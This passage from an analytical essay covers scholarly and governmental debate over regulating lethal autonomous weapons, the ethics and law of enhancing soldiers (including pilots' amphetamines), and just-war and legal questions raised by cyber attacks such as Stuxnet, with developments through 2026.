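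They also identified the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments add separate protocols on particular weapons, as a possible place for new rules. They suggested that the most effective argument for a protocol on LARs would rest on the principle against superfluous injury. That was an odd choice, because a bullet does the same damage whether a soldier or a robot fires it, and critics mainly feared that robots would shoot the wrong people. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014.

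Any treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and terrorist groups never join. The UN Security Council can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. States can also withdraw from treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack.

### Starting with soft law

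For these reasons, and because treaties take years to negotiate, Marchant and colleagues expected oversight to begin with soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct but are not legally enforceable.

The simplest form of governance is a code of conduct, which sets out how responsible people in a field should behave. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering. A year later the US National Institutes of Health made them conditions for its grants, and scientists around the world largely complied. Codes are quick to write and easy to revise. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, had already updated its guidelines six times. But anyone can write a code, and none has authority over the others. In synthetic biology, the US government and two other groups had proposed competing codes. Marchant and colleagues thought that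 much of the benefit might come from drafting a code, because countries would learn one another's intentions and limits.

Codes are weaker than the example of Asilomar suggests. The scientists there were writing rules for their own laboratories, and the government could cut off their funding. Nobody has similar power over an army. In 2011, the closest thing to a code for military robots was a South Korean proposal that dealt mostly with social problems, such as people becoming addicted to robots.

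Transgovernmental dialogue means regular, informal meetings between officials of different countries. In the Australia Group, officials from 41 nations keep a common list of materials that could go into chemical or biological weapons, and each country controls their export under its own laws. Such a dialogue needs little more than a host for the first meeting, but it depends on good faith. The Australia Group works because its members all want to keep these weapons away from others, whereas the governments that most need to agree on LARs are rivals who want them for themselves.

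Confidence-building measures come from diplomacy between enemies, where each side shares information or accepts a limit so that the other worries less about being surprised. Marchant and colleagues suggested that governments could exchange technical information on how to verify a future agreement, hold a conference, or commit to "a limited moratorium on the deployment of such systems". A government can start or stop any of these immediately and on its own, and its rivals may not be able to tell if it stops.

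The last option, a framework convention, lies between soft law and an ordinary treaty. States sign an agreement with little content, meet every year and add binding protocols when they are ready. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required very little, but it led to the Montreal Protocol, which cut ozone-depleting chemicals. A weak start attracts reluctant states, but the agreement may stay weak. The ozone agreements also had an advantage that the paper doesn't mention. When consensus fails, members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its existing limits by a two-thirds vote, whereas every decision in the CCW needs consensus.

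### Urgency without a recommendation

Marchant and colleagues did not favor any of these options, and wrote that governments could combine them. Marchant said in Arizona State University's *Article by law professor looks at implications of lethal autonomous military robots* (2011), "We're not saying that military robots should be banned". He wanted governments to consider the options "sooner rather than later". Arkin warned in the same article that people might otherwise "rue the haste" with which they had sent such systems into battle.

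The urgency came from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people know too little about a technology's harms to justify restrictions or design them well. By the time they know enough, too many interests depend on the technology for anyone to restrict it meaningfully. Marchant and colleagues thought LARs offered a chance to avoid this dilemma, because enough concern and information already existed while the weapons were still to come.

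This is only half convincing. The concern existed, but the paper's hard cases suggest that much of the information was still missing, since it is hard to draft a rule for a swarm before deciding whether the swarm is a robot. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. Soft law fits that advice, and so does a moratorium, which keeps armies from coming to depend on a weapon while people learn more about it. By that reasoning, the moratorium deserved more than the one sentence it got.

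### The dispute over a ban

Sharkey, Sparrow, Asaro and the physicist Jürgen Altmann had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in September 2009, a month before Arizona State announced CETMONS. They wanted a treaty to limit lethal autonomous robots, as well as bans on military robots in space and nuclear weapons on any robot. Marchant and colleagues wrote that the committee was small and had little momentum, but noted that campaigners outside government had also led the push for the landmine treaty.

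Momentum for a treaty came soon afterwards. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons because, it argued, such robots could not comply with the laws of war. It also urged governments to review these weapons at the earliest stages of development, and roboticists to write a code of conduct for themselves. Supporters of a ban evidently saw soft law as a supplement to a treaty.

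Two days later the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. This definition fits Aegis better than the CETMONS one does, because it describes what the weapon does after a person switches it on. The directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to approve most weapons that would select human targets, once before development and again before fielding. The directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, since an appropriate level of judgment could consist of one decision to activate the weapon.

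Several lawyers then argued against a ban. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, distinguished between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and a lawful weapon used unlawfully. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it. A machine that cannot recognize civilians could likewise be lawful, because it could be used against warships far out at sea, where there are no civilians. This is a good answer to the claim that existing law already rules out these weapons, but it doesn't address the case for a new law, which is what Human Rights Watch wanted. States banned blinding lasers, for example, without first agreeing that existing law forbade them.

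Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, leaving no obvious place for a treaty to draw a line. They wanted the United States to develop its own standards, explain them publicly and let common norms grow out of practice. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict*, also preferred to adapt existing law gradually. But if every step is small and easy to defend, norms that grow out of practice will tend to permit whatever armies have got used to, which is Collingridge's problem again. *The case for regulating fully autonomous weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, starts from a different premise, that the law of war exists to minimize suffering, above all among civilians. A ban would then be a mistake if well-regulated machines would cause less suffering than soldiers do, so the argument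 depends on Arkin's prediction about what robots will be able to do.

CETMONS members held different positions on a ban. Arkin thought one premature because it would give up a chance to save civilians. He supported a moratorium until the machines could meet the required standards, and then a careful, gradual introduction. He debated Sharkey at the first UN expert meeting on the subject, in Geneva in May 2014. Lucas was less sympathetic to the campaign. In 2014 he criticized the committee's case for a ban and preferred norms of good practice for the people who design and use unmanned systems.

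Lin spoke at the UN meeting of April 2015 on the right to life and the Martens clause, an old provision that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Supporters of a ban often rely on that clause, but Lin examined the argument more than he campaigned for it. Allenby stated his view most clearly in 2012, when he and Mattick argued that treaties on single technologies would merely patch an obsolete system. He was on the same side as the lawyers, but for nearly the opposite reason, since they thought the old law was good enough.

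A later E-International Relations article, *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots*, nevertheless cites the joint paper among works that treat a ban as unrealistic, ineffective or dangerous. This is unfair because the paper lists ways to write a ban, though readers could infer opposition from its statement that armies will certainly deploy autonomous weapons. The citation shows that the paper entered the academic debate, and Arizona State's law library has recorded 7,088 views of it, but neither fact shows that any government acted on it.

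### What governments have done since

The CCW talks started as informal expert meetings in 2014 and became more formal in 2017. In 2019 they produced eleven non-binding guiding principles. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement, and the CCW's review conference that November was the obvious occasion to start them.

Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations before the conference. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the majority could not prevail because the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement.

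Løvold (2026), who writes for an advocacy group that favors a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon the draft instead mentioned a "framework protocol", which resembles the framework convention in the 2011 paper. Delegates were puzzled, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached, and they soon dropped the idea. At about two on Saturday morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. A diplomat from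 a country that wanted new law told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The 2011 paper was right that soft law would come first. The 2019 principles were followed in 2023 by a US political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty governments endorsed. Marchant and colleagues hoped such steps would build enough trust for a treaty, but after more than ten years of talks, those steps have not done so. The paper warned that a treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to join, but it understated the problem of consent, because in a body that works by consensus, such a state can also stop the others from making a treaty among themselves.

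Those other states could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine treaty did. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want them to be ready to do so. A treaty without the main arms producers would have little direct effect on them, but it might influence them indirectly. The landmine treaty for years discouraged even the United States, which never joined, from using mines.

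The Pentagon revised its directive in 2023 and kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observed that people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

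A permanent command with its own staff and budget is the kind of interest that Collingridge thought made late regulation difficult. It may not be too late to regulate, however. According to activists cited by ABC News, armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in conflict zones in a few instances but are not yet widely used.

The United States and China also reached an understanding of sorts in November 2026. After returning from Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen described a narrower agreement, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and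 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

In the 2011 paper's terms, this agreement is a confidence-building measure. It is a weak one because nobody has explained how it works, which makes it hard to accuse the other side of breaking it. The word "involved" is also vague. Under the Pentagon's definition, a person activates an autonomous weapon, which then selects its own targets, so either country could deploy such weapons and still maintain that a human had been involved.

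## Enhanced soldiers and cyber conflict

Consortium members also wrote about enhanced soldiers and cyber conflict, which are even harder to fit into existing law than robots are. An enhanced soldier might count as a patient, a research subject or, on one reading, a weapon. A cyberattack can wreck a factory without any soldier crossing a border or anyone dying.

### Therapy, tools and enhancements

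The main work on enhanced soldiers was *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013), a report of more than 100 pages funded by the Greenwall Foundation. Lin, Mehlman and Abney thanked CETMONS and Allenby for collaboration and support, so the report was members' work done with the consortium's help, whereas the 2011 paper on robots was a joint product. Three of the report's four consultants (Edward Barrett, George Lucas and the retired general Richard O'Meara) had also signed the 2011 paper.

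They followed the bioethicist Eric Juengst in defining an enhancement as a medical or biological intervention in the body that aims to improve performance, appearance or capability beyond what health requires. Whether a drug is therapy or enhancement therefore depends on who takes it. Anabolic steroids are therapy for a patient with muscular dystrophy but an enhancement for a healthy athlete. An enhancement differs from a tool in how closely it joins the body. A phone in the pocket is a tool, but a chip in the head that searches the same databases is an enhancement, because it is always on and other people can't tell that its owner is using it.

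Both distinctions have hard cases. Lin and colleagues imagine two eight-year-old boys who are shorter than 98% of their peers, one because of his genes and the other because of a glandular problem, and ask whether growth hormone would be therapy for both. They count vaccines as therapy because they sustain health, although vaccines also let people resist germs they could not resist naturally. They would count an exoskeleton as an enhancement if it became as light as a shirt, which stretches a definition that requires an intervention in the body.

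In American law, a soldier's right to refuse a drug depends mainly on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for the use in question, and much less on whether the drug is a treatment or an enhancement.

### What a commander may order

Research ethics gives people a right to refuse, but only if they are subjects in a study. During the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders gave troops pyridostigmine bromide pills to protect them from nerve gas. The FDA had approved the drug for a muscle disease but not for this use, and it let the Pentagon give the pills without the troops' consent. Several writers on military medicine argued that this was not an experiment, because the commanders wanted to protect the troops, not study the drug. Catherine and George Annas replied that any use of an experimental product is an experiment, whatever the commander intends. Lin and colleagues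 saw some merit in this reply, since otherwise the military could avoid the rules on research by declaring a different purpose. In 1998 Congress required consent for unapproved drugs and unapproved uses, but allowed the President to waive it.

Ordinary medical ethics doesn't fit enhanced soldiers well either. It tells doctors to put the patient first. Civilian patients may refuse treatment, but soldiers generally may not refuse care that would return them to duty, and a commander can hand out pills without a doctor. When soldiers refused the FDA-approved anthrax vaccine, military judges treated the lawfulness of the order to take it as a question of law and excluded evidence about the vaccine's safety.

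Lin and colleagues found a closer model in public health, where officials may also override one person for the good of others. The Supreme Court allowed compulsory smallpox vaccination on that ground in 1905, but it also said that a state could not force someone to undergo a measure that would seriously damage his health. Armies order soldiers to do things far more dangerous than that. The public-health model therefore supports compulsion but does not settle how much risk a commander may impose.

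Lin and colleagues also asked whether an enhancement could be a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention does not define "biological agent", and nothing in its text limits the term to germs or to substances that harm the enemy directly. They argued that it might cover a drug whose only use was to put soldiers into a killing rage, and perhaps even steroids, since stronger soldiers serve "hostile purposes". The rage drug deserves legal analysis, but the steroid argument is too broad because it would also cover food, which is biological and helps soldiers fight. States wrote the convention to prevent the spread of disease and poison, and lawyers interpret a treaty partly in light of its purpose.

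The case for the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 is stronger. In *Super Soldiers*, Lin, Mehlman and colleagues (2014) repeated the 2013 report's argument about a war rhinoceros. An army that wanted to use one in a city would have to check whether it could tell soldiers from children, and the same would seem to apply to a human being altered beyond recognition. Since no clear line separates such a human from an ordinary soldier, they suggest treating every soldier as a weapon. At a conference in April 2023, which Major Kyle Brown summarized in *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers*, one participant objected that viewing people as weapons goes against long legal precedent. The suggestion is also unnecessary, because Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare", so lawyers can review an enhancement drug without classifying the soldier who takes it as a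 weapon.

### Nine conditions and the pilots' pills

None of the existing models was enough, so Lin and colleagues combined them into nine conditions for enhancing soldiers. The table applies these conditions to amphetamines for military pilots. Their report discusses the drugs at length but doesn't apply all nine conditions to them.

| Condition | What it requires | Amphetamines for pilots |
|---|---|---|
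| Legitimate military purpose | The enhancement serves a lawful mission | Staying awake on a lawful combat flight qualifies |
| Necessity | No alternative has a better ratio of risks to benefits | Strong for a lone pilot, weaker where a second pilot can take over |
| Benefits outweigh risks | Gains to the soldier, unit and state exceed harm to soldiers and civilians | Fewer exhausted pilots, against jitters, poor judgment and addiction |
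| Dignity | No humiliating or repugnant effects | Little difficulty |
| Minimal burdens | Effects are temporary or reversible if possible | A dose wears off, but addiction may not |
| Consent | Soldiers agree, where this is practical | Pilots sign a form, under pressure |
| Transparency | The public learns as much as security allows | Officers have defended the policy in public |
| Fair distribution | Nobody bears the risks or gets the benefits without good reason | Long flights are a good reason to single out pilots |
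| Accountable superiors | The military watches for commanders who abuse their power | A commander who grounds a pilot for refusing should have to justify it |

Most of the problems with enhancing soldiers involve necessity, risk and consent. In a survey of 464 American fighter pilots from the Gulf War, 57% said they had taken the amphetamine Dexedrine at least once during the six-week campaign, and 61% of those users, or about a third of all the pilots surveyed, thought it essential to their missions. The Air Force banned amphetamines after the war and allowed them again in 1996, when it was flying long missions over Eastern Europe.

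By 2002 the Air Force was dispensing 10 milligrams of the stimulant for every four hours of flight, on single-pilot fighter missions longer than eight hours and two-pilot bomber missions longer than 12. These thresholds follow the necessity condition fairly well, because a bomber pilot can rest while the other one flies. An Air Force colonel explained that a tired civilian can land and sleep, but in combat "you don't have the luxury to pull over". His argument holds for a pilot already nine hours into a flight, but it is less convincing as a reason to plan such long flights, since a commander with more crews or a closer base might not need the pills. Lin and colleagues cite the military physician Hilary Jaeger, who warned that people easily confuse operational necessity with administrative convenience.

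On risk, they reason that a drug with a 20% chance of seriously harming a soldier's health may be acceptable if it lowers the chance of a comparable injury in battle by 30%. That comparison is easy when one person bears both risks, but a drug may also endanger others. In 2002 an American F-16 returning from a ten-hour mission over Afghanistan bombed Canadian soldiers, killing four and wounding eight. The pilots blamed jitters from Dexedrine. Nobody can show that the drug caused the mistake, and an exhausted pilot might have made the same mistake without it. Still, any calculation has to include the risk to people on the ground, who had no say in what the pilots took.

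### Consent under orders and life after service

Navy pilots signed a form stating that taking Dexedrine was voluntary and that nobody could punish them for refusing, but that a commander might then find them unfit to fly the mission. The Navy probably needed the form because the FDA had not approved the drug for fatigue. Lin and colleagues found it hard to imagine a pilot refusing after so many years of training. Grounding a tired pilot is ordinary safety practice, but the commander also decided how long the mission would be, so the pilot's choice was free only within limits the commander had set.

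Lin and colleagues list consent as a condition but mostly drop it, writing that it is neither practical nor required in most cases. They rely instead on military doctors to urge caution and on an independent panel of lawyers and bioethicists with security clearances. Such a panel could stop a bad program, but it would not help an individual pilot who wanted to refuse.

Some participants at the 2023 conference wondered why consent matters so much when society sends soldiers into danger without it. One answer is that an order to hold a bridge is temporary, while an implant stays in the soldier's body after service. The army's claim on a soldier's body ought to weaken the longer an enhancement lasts, and by that standard a pill that wears off overnight is much easier to justify than a brain chip. Other participants doubted that anyone could give informed consent to a drastic enhancement, since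 nobody can know beforehand what life with it is like.

The 2013 report recommends making burdensome effects reversible where possible. Brown records more doubt about this. When two enhancements were about equally harmful, most conference participants preferred the reversible one, but removing a brain implant might damage memory or change a personality. If the enhancement had also repaired an old injury, restoring the soldier's earlier state would mean restoring the injury. Some argued that if an enhancement is so drastic that the state must later remove it, perhaps the state should not perform it. That is a sensible default, especially because almost all participants thought American care for veterans was already poor.

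Lin said in Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *New report on military human enhancements tackles ethical dilemmas* (2013) that "dangerously little has been said about ethics, law, or policy". The 2013 report surveyed projects including DARPA research that might let soldiers survive by eating grass. Ten years later, the conference participants agreed that past failures were a reason to be wary of hype about such technologies. The nine conditions are more useful for pills that armies already hand out than for most of the projects in the survey.

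### The Monterey workshop and members' own papers

The consortium discussed cyber conflict jointly at a workshop in Monterey, California, on 2–4 August, almost certainly in 2012. On 8 August, a researcher studying how international norms develop wrote in Duck of Minerva's *Field Reports* (2012) that they had spent the previous week among people associated with CETMONS. The consortium also met at Case Western Reserve in September 2014 (CETMONS, 2014).

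Lucas organized the Monterey workshop, and John Arquilla, who chaired defense analysis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gave the keynote, "Just and Unjust Cyber Wars". Arquilla said that cyber war appeals to states because they can reach a target without first fighting the forces that defend it, and possibly without deaths on the battlefield. He argued that retaliation should be proportionate to the damage and ordered by someone with due authority. He added that authority is a problem in cyber conflict because attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is often hard or impossible.

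Members wrote their papers on cyber conflict independently. Lin published *War 2.0* with the philosopher Fritz Allhoff and the computer scientist Neil Rowe in March 2012. In June the three published an essay in The Atlantic, which Nextgov reprinted as *Is it possible to wage a just cyberwar?* Lucas (2011) had already lectured at Oxford on "permissible preventive cyber warfare". Barrett's "Warfare in a New Domain", on the ethics of military cyber operations, appeared in the Journal of Military Ethics in 2013.

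### Broken machines and no deaths

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the obvious test case. It made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The worm probably ruined about a thousand centrifuges, and there is no record that it killed anyone. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

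The UN Charter forbids the "use of force" and allows self-defense against an "armed attack", but it does not use the term "act of war". The International Court of Justice has reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), which a group of lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited center in Estonia, compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical one. Physically smashing a thousand centrifuges would be a use of force, so by this test Stuxnet was too. The manual's experts agreed on that but were divided on whether it was an armed attack. The United States treats any illegal use of force as grounds for self-defense, a position Iran could use against it over Stuxnet.

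Just-war theory leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. Lin, Allhoff and Rowe pointed out that the theory's usual just cause is defense against aggression, which people normally understand as a threat to lives. A military response to an attack that kills nobody is therefore hard to justify. They thought the theory was difficult to apply in this case but, according to Stanford CIS's summary of their essay, *Could a cyberwar ever be ethical?*, held that it still applies.

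The philosopher Randall Dipert had been more skeptical in 2010, doubting that the just war tradition could handle attacks that may destroy nothing and whose perpetrators may stay hidden. James Cook, a colonel who taught at the Air Force Academy, replied in *'Cyberation' and Just War Doctrine* that cyber war differs from other war more in degree than in kind, and that war has always had ambiguous cases. Cook is right about Stuxnet, which was sabotage by unusual means. Dipert's doubt is more serious when an attack destroys nothing, such as one that freezes a country's banks for a week. Even then, a naval blockade is a partial precedent, since it can count as aggression before anyone fires a shot. But a blockade requires visible ships, so the victim knows whom to blame.

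Lucas went furthest in applying the theory. In a later published version of his argument, he held that a preventive cyber attack could be permissible if the threat was grave enough for war, other means had failed and the attack was limited to military targets. He thought Stuxnet came close to meeting this standard. The usual objection to preventive war is that it kills people over a danger that may never arrive, and a weapon that kills nobody largely avoids that objection. But the same permission would have to apply to every state. Iran could use it to justify a cyber attack on an American or Israeli weapons plant, and each side would judge for itself how grave the threat was.

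Stuxnet also spread to many computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. Rowe, in *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, put this collateral damage at $2.9 million, similar to the cost of a human death. The figure shows that a cyberattack can cost people money even when it kills no one. It is less useful for weighing proportionality, because thousands of owners each spending an afternoon cleaning a computer is not comparable to a killing.

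Arquilla's rule would have let Iran respond to Stuxnet by doing about as much damage as it had suffered. The law of self-defense instead limits force to what is needed to stop an attack or prevent its continuation. By the time engineers understood Stuxnet, the centrifuges were already broken, so bombing anyone would have been punishment rather than self-defense, unless Iran could show that more attacks were coming. Arquilla's rule is closer to the law of countermeasures, which lets a wronged state temporarily suspend some of its obligations toward the wrongdoer, in proportion to the injury. Because countermeasures may not involve force, Iran could probably have disrupted some of the attacker's networks, but could not lawfully have blown up a power station.

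### When the attacker is unknown

All of this assumes that Iran knew who had attacked it. If a government is 80% sure who attacked it and retaliates every time it is that sure, one in five of its retaliations will hit a country that did nothing. A skilled attacker can make such mistakes more likely by leaving clues that point to someone else. Under the law, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country is itself responsible for a wrongful act.

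Attribution also complicates the idea of authority. According to an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the requirement of due authority loses much of its meaning once small groups or even individuals can wage cyber war. The requirement still makes sense for governments, which can decide who may order an attack, but it does nothing to restrain criminal gangs, which governments can use to hide their own role. Rowe has suggested that responsible states put a hidden digital signature in their cyber weapons so that they can later prove which attacks were theirs. Few states would want to, because deniability is a large part of why they choose these weapons.

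Arquilla's pessimism about attribution now looks somewhat overstated. In February 2018 the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program released in June 2017, and in 2022 Western governments took less than three months to blame Russia for an attack on the satellite company Viasat. Such delays are a bigger problem for self-defense than for sanctions or criminal charges, because self-defense becomes harder to justify the longer a state waits. A victim can repair its systems, block the attack and warn others without knowing who is responsible.

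Lin came to question the military framing of cyber conflict. The publications list of the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership includes "Is Warfare the Right Frame for the Cyber Debate?", a 2014 chapter he wrote with Allhoff and Abney, and his 2016 report on whether victims of hacking may hack back. The change makes sense, since most hostile acts on networks are theft, spying or vandalism, which just-war theory barely covers.

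As of 2026, no treaty governs cyber war. UN members have agreed that the Charter applies to what states do on computer networks, but still disagree about when a cyber operation becomes an armed attack. Russia has pressed for a new treaty, while the United States and its allies have mostly preferred to clarify existing law. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, covers crime, not war. In July 2025, UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum on the security of digital technology, which was to begin work in 2026. It has no power to determine who carried out an attack. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed an independent body for that purpose in 2017, but governments have not created one.
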